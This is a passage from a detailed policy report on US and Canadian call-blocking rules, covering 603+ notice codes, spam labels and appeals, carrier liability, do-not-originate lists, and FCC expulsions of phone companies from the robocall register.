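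Callers argued that a notice is useless if their systems cannot recognise it. CUNA's *Filed Comment on USTelecom Pet. on Call Blocking Notification*, from a credit union trade group, called a standard code critical for this reason. ACA International, the debt collectors' group, objected that its members would learn from code 603 only that the recipient had declined the call. The American Bankers Association's *Notice of Ex Parte Meeting* urged the FCC to keep codes 607 and 608, or at least to set a firm date for retiring 603.

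NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, told the FCC that insisting on the specific codes could end a significant amount of blocking that protected consumers. Its warning seems to rest on USTelecom's filings, so it adds little independent support for the carriers' forecast, but it shows that a group with no stake in carriers' costs took the risk seriously.

The FCC gave the carriers most of what they wanted. TLP's *FCC Releases Robocall Order on Reconsideration, Sixth FNPRM, and Waiver Order* (2021) reports that the agency ruled in December 2021 that companies could use 603 from the January deadline. The FCC also confirmed that only analytics-based blocking required notice. The permission to use 603 was supposed to be temporary, and the agency asked how to move everyone to 607 and 608, but the permission lasted more than four years.

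In August 2022, the standards group ATIS published 603+. Most carriers preferred it because it built on a code their networks already handled. Some commenters said adding the jCard to 608, by contrast, could take years. The bankers, who had fought plain 603, now supported 603+ because its "Network Blocked" wording was unambiguous. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance still preferred 608, partly because callers' software could recognise it by its number alone.

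In February 2025 the FCC chose code 603+ as the notice for analytics-based blocking and banned the other three codes for that purpose. It cited TCN, a calling software supplier, which said that without 603+ it takes 10 to 20 hours of work to trace one wrongful block and open a dispute with the right company. The bankers wanted the change within six months, but the FCC allowed a year, and 603+ became compulsory on 25 March 2026.

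### How 603+ has worked so far

There is little evidence yet of how SIP 603+ works in practice. Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ rollout* said that the carrier would start passing the codes to its customers in phases from 3 March, leave the Reason header intact and not retry blocked calls by another route. CompliancePoint's *SIP 603+*, a compliance firm's guide written after the deadline, treats the system as fully in force. But in July, *Getting a 603 Error?* (2026), a post on the blog of the phone company QuestBlue, still told customers what they would see "once 603+ is fully deployed".

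The most likely fault is that notices lose their contact details on the way back. ECG's *SIP 603+ Compliance and Call-Blocking Mitigation for Service Providers* says that some intermediate networks strip or rewrite the header because their equipment follows rules written before 603+ existed. ECG, a consultancy that sells the fix, gives no figure for how often this happens. The explanation is still plausible, because equipment at network borders also strips call signatures.

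A notice that reaches the clinic's phone company may still not reach the clinic. The FCC requires companies to send the code to the point where the call originated, and callers need suitable equipment to read it. If the clinic sends reminders through a software maker's account, the software maker receives the code and may record the block or just show the clinic "no answer".

Nobody seems to have published the share of blocked calls that now produce a complete notice, or the share of disputes that callers win. Test calls like Number Sentry's could supply the first figure if the tester also recorded which codes came back, but only the phone companies have the second.

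### Does notice help abusers?

Carriers and analytics firms, including TNS and First Orion, argued in 2020 that immediate notice would give valuable information to bad actors. This argument depends on several premises, some more plausible than others.

The FCC rejected the claim that abusers would not know about a block unless they were notified, saying that abusers notice very small signals and change numbers as soon as fewer calls connect. Without notice, a large abuser would in fact discover a block before a small honest caller did. Suppose 30% of calls are normally answered, and a carrier that serves a third of the people called starts blocking. A robocaller making 10,000 calls would see answers fall from about 3,000 to 2,000, which could not be chance. A clinic making 30 calls would see answers fall from nine to six, which could happen on any slow day.

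The objection to notice also assumes that it lets abusers react faster or more cheaply than they already do, which is at least partly true. A code identifies a block after one call, so a scammer could keep each rented number until it stopped working. He could also vary his calling patterns to see which ones set off the filter. The 603+ notice limits this testing because it omits the score and the factors behind it, but learning whether each call was blocked is still useful to someone who can make thousands of calls.

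The caller's reaction to the notice must then get past the filter. Changing numbers often does, as the blacklist study by Pandit and colleagues showed. But the callers in that study were already changing numbers without a notice code, and Yandex estimates that scammers keep a number only briefly, so notice could add only limited harm.

Finally, the added harm must exceed the benefit to honest callers. The FCC concluded that the benefit was greater, though it measured neither. It is probably right about notice after a block, since abusers gain a little speed while small callers gain information they could hardly get otherwise. The agency refused to require notice before a block. The carriers' argument is much stronger in that case, because a scammer could make his calls or change numbers before the filter acted.

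The March 2026 deadline made it possible to check whether notice helps abusers. If it does, the numbers they use should now go out of service sooner after a first block than they did in 2025. Analytics firms have the records to make this comparison.

Carriers also worry that providing contact details will invite complaints. TransNexus' *SIP 603+ blocking notification* advises phone companies to prepare for a possible "flood of invalid redress requests". TransNexus sells a tool that checks whether the carrier blocked the call being disputed. With such a check, carriers can reject invalid requests and still inform honest callers.

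### Labels bring no notice

The clinic receives no code if the patient's phone rings with "Scam Likely" on the screen. It also receives none if an app on her handset rejects the call. CompliancePoint says such a call will usually look unanswered in the caller's records. A clinic that sees no 603+ codes may therefore still have a bad label on every network.

In 2020 the FCC declined to require any appeal process for labels. It argued that a labelled call still reaches the recipient, who can decide whether to answer, and that the caller can leave a message. This argument is weaker given how often a warning made people decline calls from known numbers in Sherman and colleagues' experiment. The FCC also accepted that whether a label is wrong often depends on how much the caller and recipient each value the call. That fairly describes disputes over debt collectors' calls, but some labels are plainly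 false. ACA International complained to Congress in *The Impact of Call-blocking* (2019) that lawful collectors were showing up as "suspected scam".

In one possible exception, the FCC said that a caller may be entitled to a remedy if a phone company shows customers the call's authentication result and this discourages them from answering. The appeal rules could then cover an "Unverified Caller" label but not a "Scam Likely" label, which is more damaging.

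For other labels, callers depend on a voluntary code. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), adopted in April, covers both blocks and labels. Participating companies commit to deciding at least 95% of valid requests within two business days, or one for critical calls such as fraud alerts and urgent medical notices. USTelecom's earlier *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2021) had the same 95% target but allowed two days for the requests it covered. An ordinary appointment reminder would probably not count as critical, so a clinic that complained on Tuesday about reminders for Thursday appointments might get its answer too late.

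The code also lets companies refuse requests from callers who have no reasonable belief that their calls are being blocked or labelled, and warns that confusing blocking with labelling can cause delay. Both provisions discourage careless mass complaints, but they disadvantage callers who get no notice of labels and have to guess. Even after a successful appeal, the analytics firm can restore the label on new evidence or let the correction expire.

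The clinic may also have to appeal several times, because a correction at one analytics firm does not bind the others. A list that National Law Review reprinted in 2022 gave separate contacts for Altice, AT&T and Hiya, Comcast and others. USTelecom now runs a website that helps callers find the right contact.

### Paying to clear a label

In 2020 some callers reported demands for payment to clear their labels, including one for $500 a month. The federal ban on charges covers complaints about blocking and authentication but does not mention labels. USTelecom's 2026 code partly fills this gap. Under the code, participating companies should not ask for a fee, require callers to register their numbers or open an account, or use the appeal to market other services. Only participating companies have made these promises, and the code sets no penalty for breaking them.

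Callers can still pay for help with labels. Bandwidth sells a service that monitors numbers and contests wrong blocks and labels, and CompliancePoint recommends paying for something similar. The fees cover finding and handling the problem, not the appeal itself, but that difference matters less to a caller who has no other way to learn about a label. These services also weaken the case for keeping labels secret from callers, because a spammer who passes the vendor's checks can buy the same information.

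It is unclear whether any firm still charges for the appeal itself, because nobody collects the figures. A small clinic can do some of the monitoring free by calling staff members' phones on each large network. It would have to repeat the test regularly, and could still miss a label, because labels can vary from call to call.

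## Who may block, who must, and who is liable

A clinic that loses its appeal over blocked reminder calls might want the phone company to pay for the missed appointments. The company's liability depends on its legal position when it blocked the calls. A company with a duty to carry calls breaks the law by blocking one. Permission to block lifts that duty for certain calls but still lets the company connect them, while a duty to block requires the company to stop them. If the company is protected from liability, the clinic cannot recover its losses even when the company blocked its reminders by mistake.

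### The duty to complete calls

US law treats traditional phone companies as common carriers, businesses that must serve the public on reasonable terms. For a long time the FCC held that blocking calls generally broke this duty and allowed exceptions only in "rare and limited circumstances", according to its 2017 order (Federal Register, 2018). Internet-calling companies that connect to the public network could not block calls either.

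A phone company that recognised fraudulent calls therefore could not be sure it was allowed to block such calls. In 2016 an industry group, the Robocall Strike Force, asked the FCC for guidance. FCC staff confirmed that a company may block calls showing a particular number if the number's holder asks. In November 2017 the agency wrote this into its rules and also let companies block calls showing three kinds of numbers that nobody holds: invalid numbers, numbers not allocated to any phone company, and numbers not assigned to any customer. Companies that blocked calls outside these categories still risked breaching their duty to complete calls.

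The FCC reasoned that nobody would lawfully display an impossible number, since the recipient could not call it back. But *The New York Times* had displayed 111-111-1111 on its calls for years. The FCC's examples of invalid numbers include those that repeat a single digit (except 888-888-8888, which is assignable), so a phone company could now block those calls.

ZipDX and ATIS predicted that robocallers would switch to other numbers. The FCC replied that protecting numbers such as the tax authority's was still worthwhile because scammers find them especially useful. Both points are fairly sound, since many robocallers now rent genuine numbers but cannot rent the tax authority's.

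### Blocking by default

The 2017 permission covered only calls that were almost certainly illegal. In June 2019 the FCC also let companies block *unwanted* calls, using "any reasonable analytics", for every customer who did not opt out. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019), many companies had offered such blocking only to customers who signed up. The agency thought inertia kept people who would have liked the protection from signing up, and that recruiting customers one by one was expensive for small carriers.

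The FCC argued that customers have a legal right to block calls to their own phones, so a company may do it for them. But the FCC also said this right holds "as long as the consumer makes the choice to do so". If inertia stops people from joining a programme they would like, it also keeps them in one they would dislike. To address this, the FCC required companies to explain in plain language how they choose which calls to block, that they may block wanted calls, and how to opt out. Staying in the programme after reading this is arguably consent, but a customer who never reads it hasn't made a choice. For programmes that block everyone outside a customer's contact list, the FCC required companies to get customers' agreement in advance instead of letting them opt out later.

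Some callers objected that customers wanted their calls. The FCC said those customers could opt out of the blocking programme. That is a poor remedy for a patient who wants her clinic's reminders, because she would also lose the programme's protection against scams, and she may not know that it has blocked the clinic.

The FCC refused to prescribe exactly when a company may block, because detailed rules would help callers evade the filters and would soon become outdated. It did require companies to apply their analytics without discriminating or favouring particular competitors. The ruling also defined blocking broadly enough to include sending a call straight to voicemail and having a machine question the caller, according to National Law Review.

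### The 2020 safe harbour

The TRACED Act directed the FCC to protect companies that block calls by mistake, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). The agency did so in July 2020 by creating a safe harbour for terminating providers that unintentionally block wanted calls (FCC, 2020). To qualify, a provider must use reasonable analytics that take account of call signatures where available, and must let customers opt out. The FCC also bars it from adding a separate charge for blocking to customers' bills. In December 2020 the agency extended similar protection to network-wide blocking of calls that are highly likely to be illegal. Customers cannot opt out of this blocking.

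The protection applies to liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules, so it does not obviously cover a claim under state law, such as defamation. It covers blocking but does not mention labels on a ringing phone. Some carriers may not meet the condition about signatures if Numeracle is right that analytics engines frequently ignore them. Because the safe harbour covers "unintended or inadvertent" blocking, a company that keeps blocking a clinic's calls after accepting that they are genuine would have trouble relying on it, though this reading seems to be untested.

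The old duty to complete calls still applies. In its 2026 code, USTelecom tells its members that they are "generally obligated to complete all calls" but may block calls under the safe harbour.

### How a do-not-originate list works

The FCC turned the permission to block into a duty when a call shows a number that no genuine call should. It required gateway providers to block such calls in 2022 and extended the duty to every US provider in the call path in February 2025. The wider duty took effect on 15 December 2025 (FCC, 2025). The agency can also order companies to refuse all of one provider's traffic. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that it did so in March 2026.

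The lists are based on how the United States assigns phone numbers. A numbering plan determines which ten-digit numbers are valid. An administrator allocates valid numbers to phone companies, which assign them to customers, and each customer decides whether to make calls from the number. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) allows four kinds of entry on the lists. The last column gives examples of how each kind could block an honest caller's calls.

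| Kind of number | Why it is on the list | How an honest call could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The numbering plan does not allow it | An office phone system has the wrong settings |
| Unallocated | No phone company has received it | A company has just received it, and the list is out of date |
| Unused | A phone company holds it, but no customer does | A customer got it this morning |
| Inbound-only | Its holder never calls from it and asked for blocking | The holder starts making calls from it |

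The company's equipment blocks a call if the displayed number is on the list, regardless of how many calls the caller makes, how long they last or whether anyone has complained. A school can therefore ring thousands of parents at six in the morning without the list blocking its calls, whereas an engine that scores behaviour has to predict whether a burst like that is spam. Because the list relies on facts about the number, it produces fewer errors, but it also misses every scammer who rents a genuine number.

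There is no single national list of numbers to block. Somos, a company that manages phone numbers, told the FCC that about 70% of ten-digit combinations should never originate a call because no carrier holds them. It wanted every provider to block all the categories that may be blocked. The FCC refused, partly because some older equipment cannot hold that many entries. Providers may choose their own lists, but they must include inbound-only government numbers on request, and private inbound-only numbers on request if scammers have used them to impersonate the holder. The FCC may reject a list that leaves out obvious numbers.

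A phone company may treat a number as unused only if it holds the number itself or has confirmation from the holder that is valid at the time of blocking. The timing matters because a number that belongs on a blocking list on Friday may be assigned to a new clinic on Monday. The clinic's phone company can remove the number from its own list automatically when it assigns it, but another company that copied the entry may still be blocking the number on Tuesday. The FCC accepts that some companies cannot update their lists in real time, and says they can leave unused numbers off.

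The agency sees an advantage in differing lists, since a call crosses several networks and one company may catch what another misses. But each network also adds a chance of error. If four companies carry the clinic's call and each independently has a 1% chance of holding an outdated entry, the risk of a wrongful block is almost 4%. The clinic may not learn the cause, because companies don't have to send a notice code for list-based blocks. It can still clear itself by proving that the number is now in use, whereas no single fact would clear a clinic with a bad score.

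### What the FCC left out in 2025

Banks, other business callers, cable companies and consumer groups supported the wider duty. USTelecom thought it unnecessary because many companies already blocked from such lists. The Cloud Communications Alliance asked for a safe harbour for list-based blocking, but the FCC declined, saying it was unclear what liability a company would face and that it knew of no company that had faced any since 2017. It also refused blanket protection for companies that leave a number off their lists because such protection, it said, would make the duty "toothless".

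The FCC also declined to require analytics-based blocking "at this time", without elaborating. There are good reasons to treat it differently. The agency can check whether a company let through a call from an unallocated number, but to enforce a duty to block by score, it would have to decide what score is too high. A company penalized for missing scams but protected when it blocked genuine calls would also have a strong incentive to block too much.

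Inside Global Tech's *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that the FCC has since asked, more narrowly, whether companies should have to use analytics to detect and block calls from abroad. According to Mondaq, the FCC also proposed that companies already using analytics should count foreign origin as a factor. The patient's daughter in Spain might then start with a worse score than a scammer calling from Ohio.

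### Emergency calls

Phone companies may not block a call to 911, whatever its score. The FCC (2024) repeated this rule even in a notice about Alliant Financial, a provider it suspected of originating large numbers of unlawful robocalls.

Calls *from* emergency services have weaker protection. In 2019 the FCC told companies to make "all feasible efforts" to avoid blocking them. The difference is sensible because a scammer who dials 911 reaches only an emergency centre, but he can easily display an emergency centre's number when he calls someone else. If companies could never block that number, he could use it to get past every filter. Under the weaker rule, however, companies can still block genuine emergency calls by mistake. USTelecom told the FCC that carriers already had to troubleshoot in some cases to make sure that public safety calls got through.

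### Lawsuits over labels

No caller labelled as spam appears to have sued a carrier or an analytics firm in a widely reported case, although a lawsuit could have been settled privately. Defamation is the obvious ground, since customers who see "Scam Likely" are reading a damaging description of the caller. A carrier would probably answer that "likely" expresses an estimate. The caller would also have to show which losses the label caused, and few callers know how many people declined to answer because of it.

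Fear of a defamation suit may discourage criticism of the labels, because only the analytics firms have most of the facts critics would need to defend themselves. Commsrisk wrote that several industry insiders considered American spam labelling unsatisfactory, but that it was difficult to say more because the firms might sue over statements that critics could not support with hard facts.

Suits against callers are much easier to bring. Nomorobo sued over more than 2,300 debt-collection calls made to its decoy lines on behalf of the lender Synchrony. It said that nobody called had an account with Synchrony or had agreed to the calls. At up to $1,500 a call, the claim could reach about $3.5 million. A possible weakness is that Nomorobo needs robocalls for its business. According to Checkbook's *New Attempt to Stop the Robocall Epidemic*, the firm argues that the calls harmed it because its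 phone company charges for each one. The law sets damages for each illegal call, so the recipient need not prove the size of her loss, whereas a wrongly blocked caller has no fixed sum to claim.

### Who should bear the cost of a mistake

Consumer groups argue that people do not expect their phone service to deliver fraud, and that companies should not have to deliver it. Blocking by default also protects people who would never find the setting. EPIC's *APA Comments*, a filing by consumer advocates, adds that weak enforcement hurts honest callers, who place more than two billion robocalls a month. Their calls often pass through the same companies as illegal ones, which makes carriers further along suspicious of both. This is a good argument for stopping illegal calls early, but a weaker one for stricter scoring at the receiving end, where most of the mistakes happen.

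Callers argue that blocking companies should be liable because they otherwise don't pay for their mistakes. The clinic is not the blocking company's customer, and the patient may never learn that she missed a call. Carriers do pay when they block too little. The FCC says a customer-service call from someone annoyed by robocalls can cost a carrier more than ten dollars. Without liability, carriers have a much stronger financial reason to stop bad calls than to let good ones through.

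Carriers reply that they have to judge billions of calls before the phone rings, with very little information. If every wrong block could lead to a lawsuit, the safest policy would be to connect every call, and spammers might be among those most eager to sue. Carriers also want the freedom to adapt. Neustar told the FCC that companies need to fit their lists to their own customers and traffic.

The carriers are probably right about first mistakes. Their argument is much weaker once a clinic has reported an error and proved who it is, because the company then has time to investigate rather than guess. Requiring companies to pay a fixed amount for errors they fail to correct by a deadline would give callers some leverage without making every block a legal risk.

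### One algorithm, approved in advance

In the United States, a company can start blocking with any analytics it considers reasonable, and callers can challenge the blocking afterwards. In Canada, under section 36 of the Telecommunications Act, a carrier may not "control the content" of the calls it carries without first getting approval from the regulator, the CRTC. Bell Canada therefore had to apply in 2019 before it could test its AI-based blocking.

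Most parties who commented on Bell's proposed system opposed it (CRTC, 2020). The system would check every call that crossed Bell's network, including calls between other companies' customers, and Bell said that it had no technical way to limit the system to its own customers or let people opt in. Rogers, a rival carrier, warned that Bell might block newly assigned numbers. Another objector, Marc Nanni, assumed an error rate of 0.2% and expected thousands of calls to be wrongly blocked. The regulator still approved a 90-day trial, limited to blocking calls that try to obtain money, property or services by deceit, a much narrower target than the "unwanted" calls that American companies may block.

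Bell had blocked about 1.12 billion calls by October 2021, and it told the regulator that 38% of them were only passing through its network. CRTC (2021), which made the permission permanent, acknowledges that the lack of confirmed false positives does not prove there were none. At Nanni's assumed rate, about 2.2 million of the blocked calls would have been legitimate. The regulator had stronger grounds for confidence than the lack of confirmed errors, because it had examined how Bell verified fraud before blocking. Outsiders could not repeat that examination, because Bell had asked to keep its entire description of the mechanism confidential and the regulator let parties see some of the details only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

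Two academics, Fenwick McKelvey and Reza Rajabiun, argued that the absence of reported errors might reflect a cumbersome complaint process. They asked for an independent assessment of the algorithm's effects. The regulator refused, partly on the grounds that such assessments are meant to find problems before a system is in use, and this one had already been running for more than a year. That is a weak reason, because a trial is a good opportunity to look for unreported errors.

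As a condition of the permanent approval, Bell must report to the regulator each year on how many calls it blocks and how quickly. It must answer a complaint from another phone company within two business days and copy the regulator. It may use the data only for blocking. Bell can adjust the algorithm as fraudsters change their methods if it tells the regulator within 60 days, but the approval does not cover changes to the system's basic structure or its safeguards against wrongful blocks.

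The Canadian regulator therefore knows more about Bell's filter than the FCC is likely to know about an American carrier's, but a blocked caller in Canada learns less. The regulator did not require Bell to tell customers about the system because it judged the risk to legitimate calls "low to non-existent". An American clinic blocked by analytics should now receive a code with contact details, while a Canadian clinic blocked by Bell hears a busy tone and may reasonably assume the patient is on another call.

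## Cutting off whole phone companies

Bell's system and its American counterparts screen calls by their numbers and patterns, so scammers can respond by switching numbers. Finding another phone company to carry their calls is harder. The FCC therefore increasingly judges the phone companies, and orders the rest of the industry to refuse all calls from an expelled company. Whether the clinic's reminders get through then depends partly on its phone company's other customers.

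### What a company must do to stay connected

A phone company may accept calls directly from another only if the other company has a filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of phone companies. In the filing, an officer declares under penalty of perjury that the company has a programme against illegal robocalls, and states how much of its network signs calls. The company must also describe its precautions, name its parents and affiliates, and disclose any robocall investigation in the past two years. According to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*, companies must now renew their filings every year, and a false entry carries a base fine of $10,000.

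Every filer also promises to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. The Industry Traceback Group, which USTelecom set up, does most of the tracing, and its search can end if one company doesn't respond. When the group reaches the originating provider, it asks which customer made the call. If the customer claims that the call was legal, the provider has to explain on what grounds.

A third rule, known as "know your upstream provider", requires each company to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies handing it calls are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. Each company is currently largely free to choose which steps to take.

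Finally, a company must keep its call-signing credential. STI-GA, the Governance Authority for call signing, reports that 99 companies lost their credentials in 2025 for not paying their fees, and another 99 for not supplying the data used to set the fees. Only seven lost them after the FCC deleted their filings.

A company that breaks these rules can lose its access in several ways:

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What triggers it | When it takes effect |
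|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary blocking | Any company further along the route | The company fails to curb illegal traffic within 48 hours of an FCC notice, or lacks effective checks on customers | Once the blocking company has told the FCC its reasons |
| Blocking order | The FCC | Inadequate answers to a notice and an initial order, or more calls of the same kind | 30 days after the final order |
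| Removal from the register | The FCC | A false or incomplete filing, including a broken promise to answer tracebacks | Within two business days |
| Loss of the signing credential | The call-signing authorities | Removal from the register, unpaid fees or missing data, among other things | The company can no longer obtain certificates |

The FCC can combine the middle two, as it did in its *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* against SK Teleco. The two-day deadline then makes the 30-day one largely irrelevant.

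### Fourteen months from notice to removal

In July 2025, the Industry Traceback Group reported that nine companies had each left several traceback requests unanswered. In August, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, warned one of them, Advantage Investors, that it was breaking the FCC's rules. The FCC emailed all nine on 29 September and gave them 14 days to answer the requests.

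None of them did. On 27 August 2026, the FCC (2026) gave them a final 14 days to answer or explain themselves. Each company had promised in its filing to answer tracebacks, so failing to answer them was enough to make the filing deficient, and the FCC did not have to prove that the company had carried illegal calls.

The agency removed eight of the nine on 13 November and gave other companies two days to stop accepting their calls, as Keith reported in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026). If these were business days, as in the FCC's other removal orders, the deadline was Tuesday 17 November.

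That is 414 days after the first FCC notice, and the companies' two deadlines account for only 28 of them. A long federal shutdown in late 2025 may explain some of the delay, but the agency took more than ten months to follow up on the first missed deadline. At Yandex's estimate of 78 minutes per number, a scammer could have used up more than 7,600 numbers in those 414 days. According to TLP, the FCC moved faster against Belthrough, whose traffic included calls impersonating banks and internet providers. It sent the first notice in September 2025 and issued its final order the following March.

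### A company that said it had stopped

Digital Solutions, a Denver company, answered its tracebacks. Investigators had linked it to 51 recorded calls made to mobile phones between May and July 2025. Nineteen offered a preapproved loan of up to $41,000, and others promised tax relief from a "Tax Resolution Unit". The company confirmed that it had put all 51 calls on the network and named three customers as the source. It said the customers had consent for 15 of the calls.

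That August, it originated 11 more such calls to mobile numbers that nobody was using, so nobody could have consented to them. Most came from the customer that had claimed consent for the earlier 15 calls.

On 2 April 2026, in its *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), the FCC gave Digital Solutions 14 days to investigate, block similar calls and report back. The company replied by email on 5 May, nearly three weeks late. It said it had dropped the customers long ago and that no such calls had occurred since 12 August 2025. In its *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026), the FCC found this reply incomplete. Digital Solutions had not certified that it was blocking the calls, set out a plan for stopping similar ones or explained why it had left some calls unsigned. (The April notice gave the number of unsigned calls as 13, but its list contained ten.)

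In October the FCC ordered other companies to block Digital Solutions' traffic, as Keith reported in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (2026). Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* explains that the company never gave the agency a satisfactory explanation of how it would keep illegal robocalls off its network.

The June order cites no suspicious call later than mid-August 2025, so Digital Solutions may have stopped the calls more than seven months before the FCC's first notice. If so, the agency expelled it mainly for failing to document its reforms. The FCC still had good reason to ask for more than an email claiming reform, since any company can send one and this company had already relayed one customer's dubious claim of consent. But the agency could have asked much sooner.

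### Vetting the company upstream

In May 2026 the FCC proposed specific steps that companies must take to know their upstream providers (FCC, 2026). TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* summarises these steps, which were only proposed despite the word "adopted" in the title. A company would have to collect information directly from each provider that hands it calls, verify it and keep the records for four years. It would also have to use call analytics to monitor the provider's traffic continuously for illegal calls, missing signatures and wrong grades.

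The FCC repeated much of the list in July, in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), because it may want the same information in the register. The information includes the address of a real office rather than a mail drop, copies of the owners' identity documents, and the name of everyone who holds at least 10% of the company. It also includes investigations in the past five years and any carrier that has refused the company service over illegal calls or rule-breaking.

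If the checks suggested that a provider was not a genuine business or was likely to send illegal calls, the company would have to refuse its traffic. It would also have to refuse traffic from any provider that sends internet-based calls without a signing credential.

That last condition would matter more because the FCC also wants the Governance Authority to oversee phone companies more closely. A company that loses its credential can now still send unsigned calls, and many of these get through. Under the May proposals, the companies it connects to would have to refuse its calls, so an industry body could in effect expel a company without an FCC order. Of the 99 companies that lost their credentials over unpaid fees in 2025, 40 later paid and got them back. The smallest companies pay $450 a year. Restoring a credential can take up to five business days, so without a grace period, a clinic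 could lose its outgoing calls for a week because its carrier missed that payment.

The July proposal would also extend the register and tighten its requirements. The FCC believes that dialling platforms, call centres and cloud services already count as phone companies if they offer calling with US numbers. On this reading, the maker of the clinic's reminder software might need its own filing, which would partly answer the question Numeracle raised in 2023. The agency would also require companies to take "affirmative, effective measures" instead of "reasonable steps", and to do so against all illegal calls, not only illegal robocalls.

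Some of the current filings are clearly unreliable. Companies report full or partial call signing in 6,689 filings, but the Governance Authority lists only 2,143 authorised companies. The FCC asks whether companies are sharing credentials. Many filings may instead be wrong.

In November, 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. On November 19, the agency voted to bar Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, which Phillips reports was meant to prevent espionage as well as scam calls. The ban therefore seems to depend at least partly on where a company comes from, whereas the other sanctions depend on what it has done. The firms might still be able to rent numbers from another carrier.

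### Are a few companies responsible?

Sanctions against whole companies make most sense if a few of them carry much of the bad traffic, and there is some evidence that they do. In TransNexus's August figures, C-graded calls from the ten worst signing companies were far more likely to be robocalls than C-graded calls in general. Refusing only those companies' C-graded calls would therefore block far fewer other calls per robocall than refusing all C-graded calls.

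But expelling a company also stops its A- and B-graded calls, and those grades made up almost three-quarters of the calls these ten companies signed. TransNexus ranked the companies by the share of their calls that were robocalls, so some of them may carry very few calls. Nobody seems to have published what share of all illegal calls comes through the worst ten or fifty companies.

Companies can also change their behaviour under pressure. In August 2025 the attorneys general's task force sent warning letters to 37 small providers. State AG Report's *AGs Call Out Major Providers in Ongoing Robocall Crackdown* gives the task force's own account of the results: 13 left the FCC's register, 19 stopped appearing in tracebacks and at least four dropped high-risk customers. These groups may overlap, since a company that loses its connections will stop appearing in tracebacks. The providers that dropped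 high-risk customers are the best evidence of reform.

The task force then told four large carriers, including Lumen and Bandwidth, to stop routing millions of suspected illegal robocalls. Expelling a carrier that large would cut off so many honest callers that the threat is hard to believe. The harshest penalty is therefore likely to fall on small companies, even when a large one passes on more bad calls.

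### What happens to the other customers

If the FCC removes the clinic's phone company from the register, the clinic can still dial 911 and receive calls, but its reminder calls stop going through. The clinic may take days to realise what is wrong, because the FCC sends its removal orders to the company and does not require anyone to tell the company's customers. The clinic may not get a 603+ notice either, because that rule covers blocking by analytics at the receiving end of the call. Appealing about its own number would not help, because the block applies to the whole phone company.

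The largest test of this came in August 2025, when the FCC removed 1,203 filings at once because the companies had not updated them. Carriers had to stop accepting the companies' traffic within two days, according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, a law firm's alert. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026) reports a "large influx" of requests for reinstatement afterward. To limit disruption to consumers, the agency provisionally restored companies that asked to return and had tried to correct their filings. It has warned companies not to expect this again.

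In September 2026 the FCC removed 14 of the restored companies for a second time, including Conference America and Dixie Net Communications. The reason was again missing information, not robocalls. The companies had received at least five notices, but their customers probably had no warning. The FCC has not published how many people lost service in either round.

Keith reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, but the August 2025 order could account for up to 86% of them. The total mainly measures neglected paperwork, so it is a poor guide to how many companies the FCC caught carrying illegal calls.

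Vetting also costs small carriers more in proportion to their size. The FCC expects that adding the information to the register will cost companies a negligible amount extra, because they would already have compiled it for their neighbours. Compiling and checking it still takes staff time, and a rural carrier has far fewer customers to spread that cost over. A large carrier might also decide that investigating a small provider costs more than the provider's business is worth, and drop it without evidence of wrongdoing.

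### Coming back under another name

A removed company cannot file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus, but its owner can set up a new company or use an existing one. The Governance Authority ran into this problem when it compared its own list with the more than 2,000 companies facing removal and found only 52 possible matches. It learned that a company may let one filing lapse because it has another under the name of an affiliate or owner. Some of these arrangements are innocent, since phone companies often merge.

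Three of the companies that ignored tracebacks in the FCC's August 2026 order (Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream) may have the same owner. They have consecutive register numbers, 20527 to 20529, and all filed on 11 April 2024, though they may only have used the same consultant. The ownership details proposed in July would help the FCC tell the difference, but only if somebody checks them, because a person hiding behind several companies might also give false owners' names.

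### Have robocalls fallen?

There were about 14% fewer scam and telemarketing robocalls in July 2026 than in an average month of 2025. The expulsions may have contributed, but one month is weak evidence, and call signing, filters and lawsuits were also being used against these calls.

Following individual campaigns would be a better test. The Industry Traceback Group already labels the recordings it traces, such as "Loan-Approval-P5" for the loan calls from Digital Solutions. It could check how soon each campaign reappears through another company after an expulsion, and compare this with campaigns whose phone companies stayed connected. If the same recording usually returns within a week, an expulsion achieves little more than blocking a number and harms the company's honest customers much more.

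## Verified names, paid display and anonymous callers

Blocking calls and expelling phone companies are meant to keep bad callers out. The FCC also wants to help good callers identify themselves. The patient could then see the clinic's name on her screen and decide whether to answer, though the name is useful to her only if somebody has checked it.

### Where the name on the screen comes from

A verified number is one that a phone company says the caller may use. The name displayed beside the number can be any text. It is verified only when somebody checks it against evidence, such as company records or an identity card.

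In the older American name system, called CNAM (short for "calling name"), the patient's phone company looks up the caller's number in a database, usually paying a small fee each time. A scammer who spoofs the clinic's number therefore gets the clinic's name as well. According to TransNexus, Numeracle told the FCC that CNAM is unverified and easily spoofed, and asked the agency to end it.

With Rich Call Data (RCD), the name travels with the call. The FCC describes the method in its October 2025 proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2025):

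1. The clinic gives its phone company a name and, if it likes, a logo or other details.
2. The phone company, or a firm working for it, checks them.
3. The phone company puts the name in a signed token, as it does with the clinic's number.
4. The patient's phone company checks the signature and sends the name to her handset.

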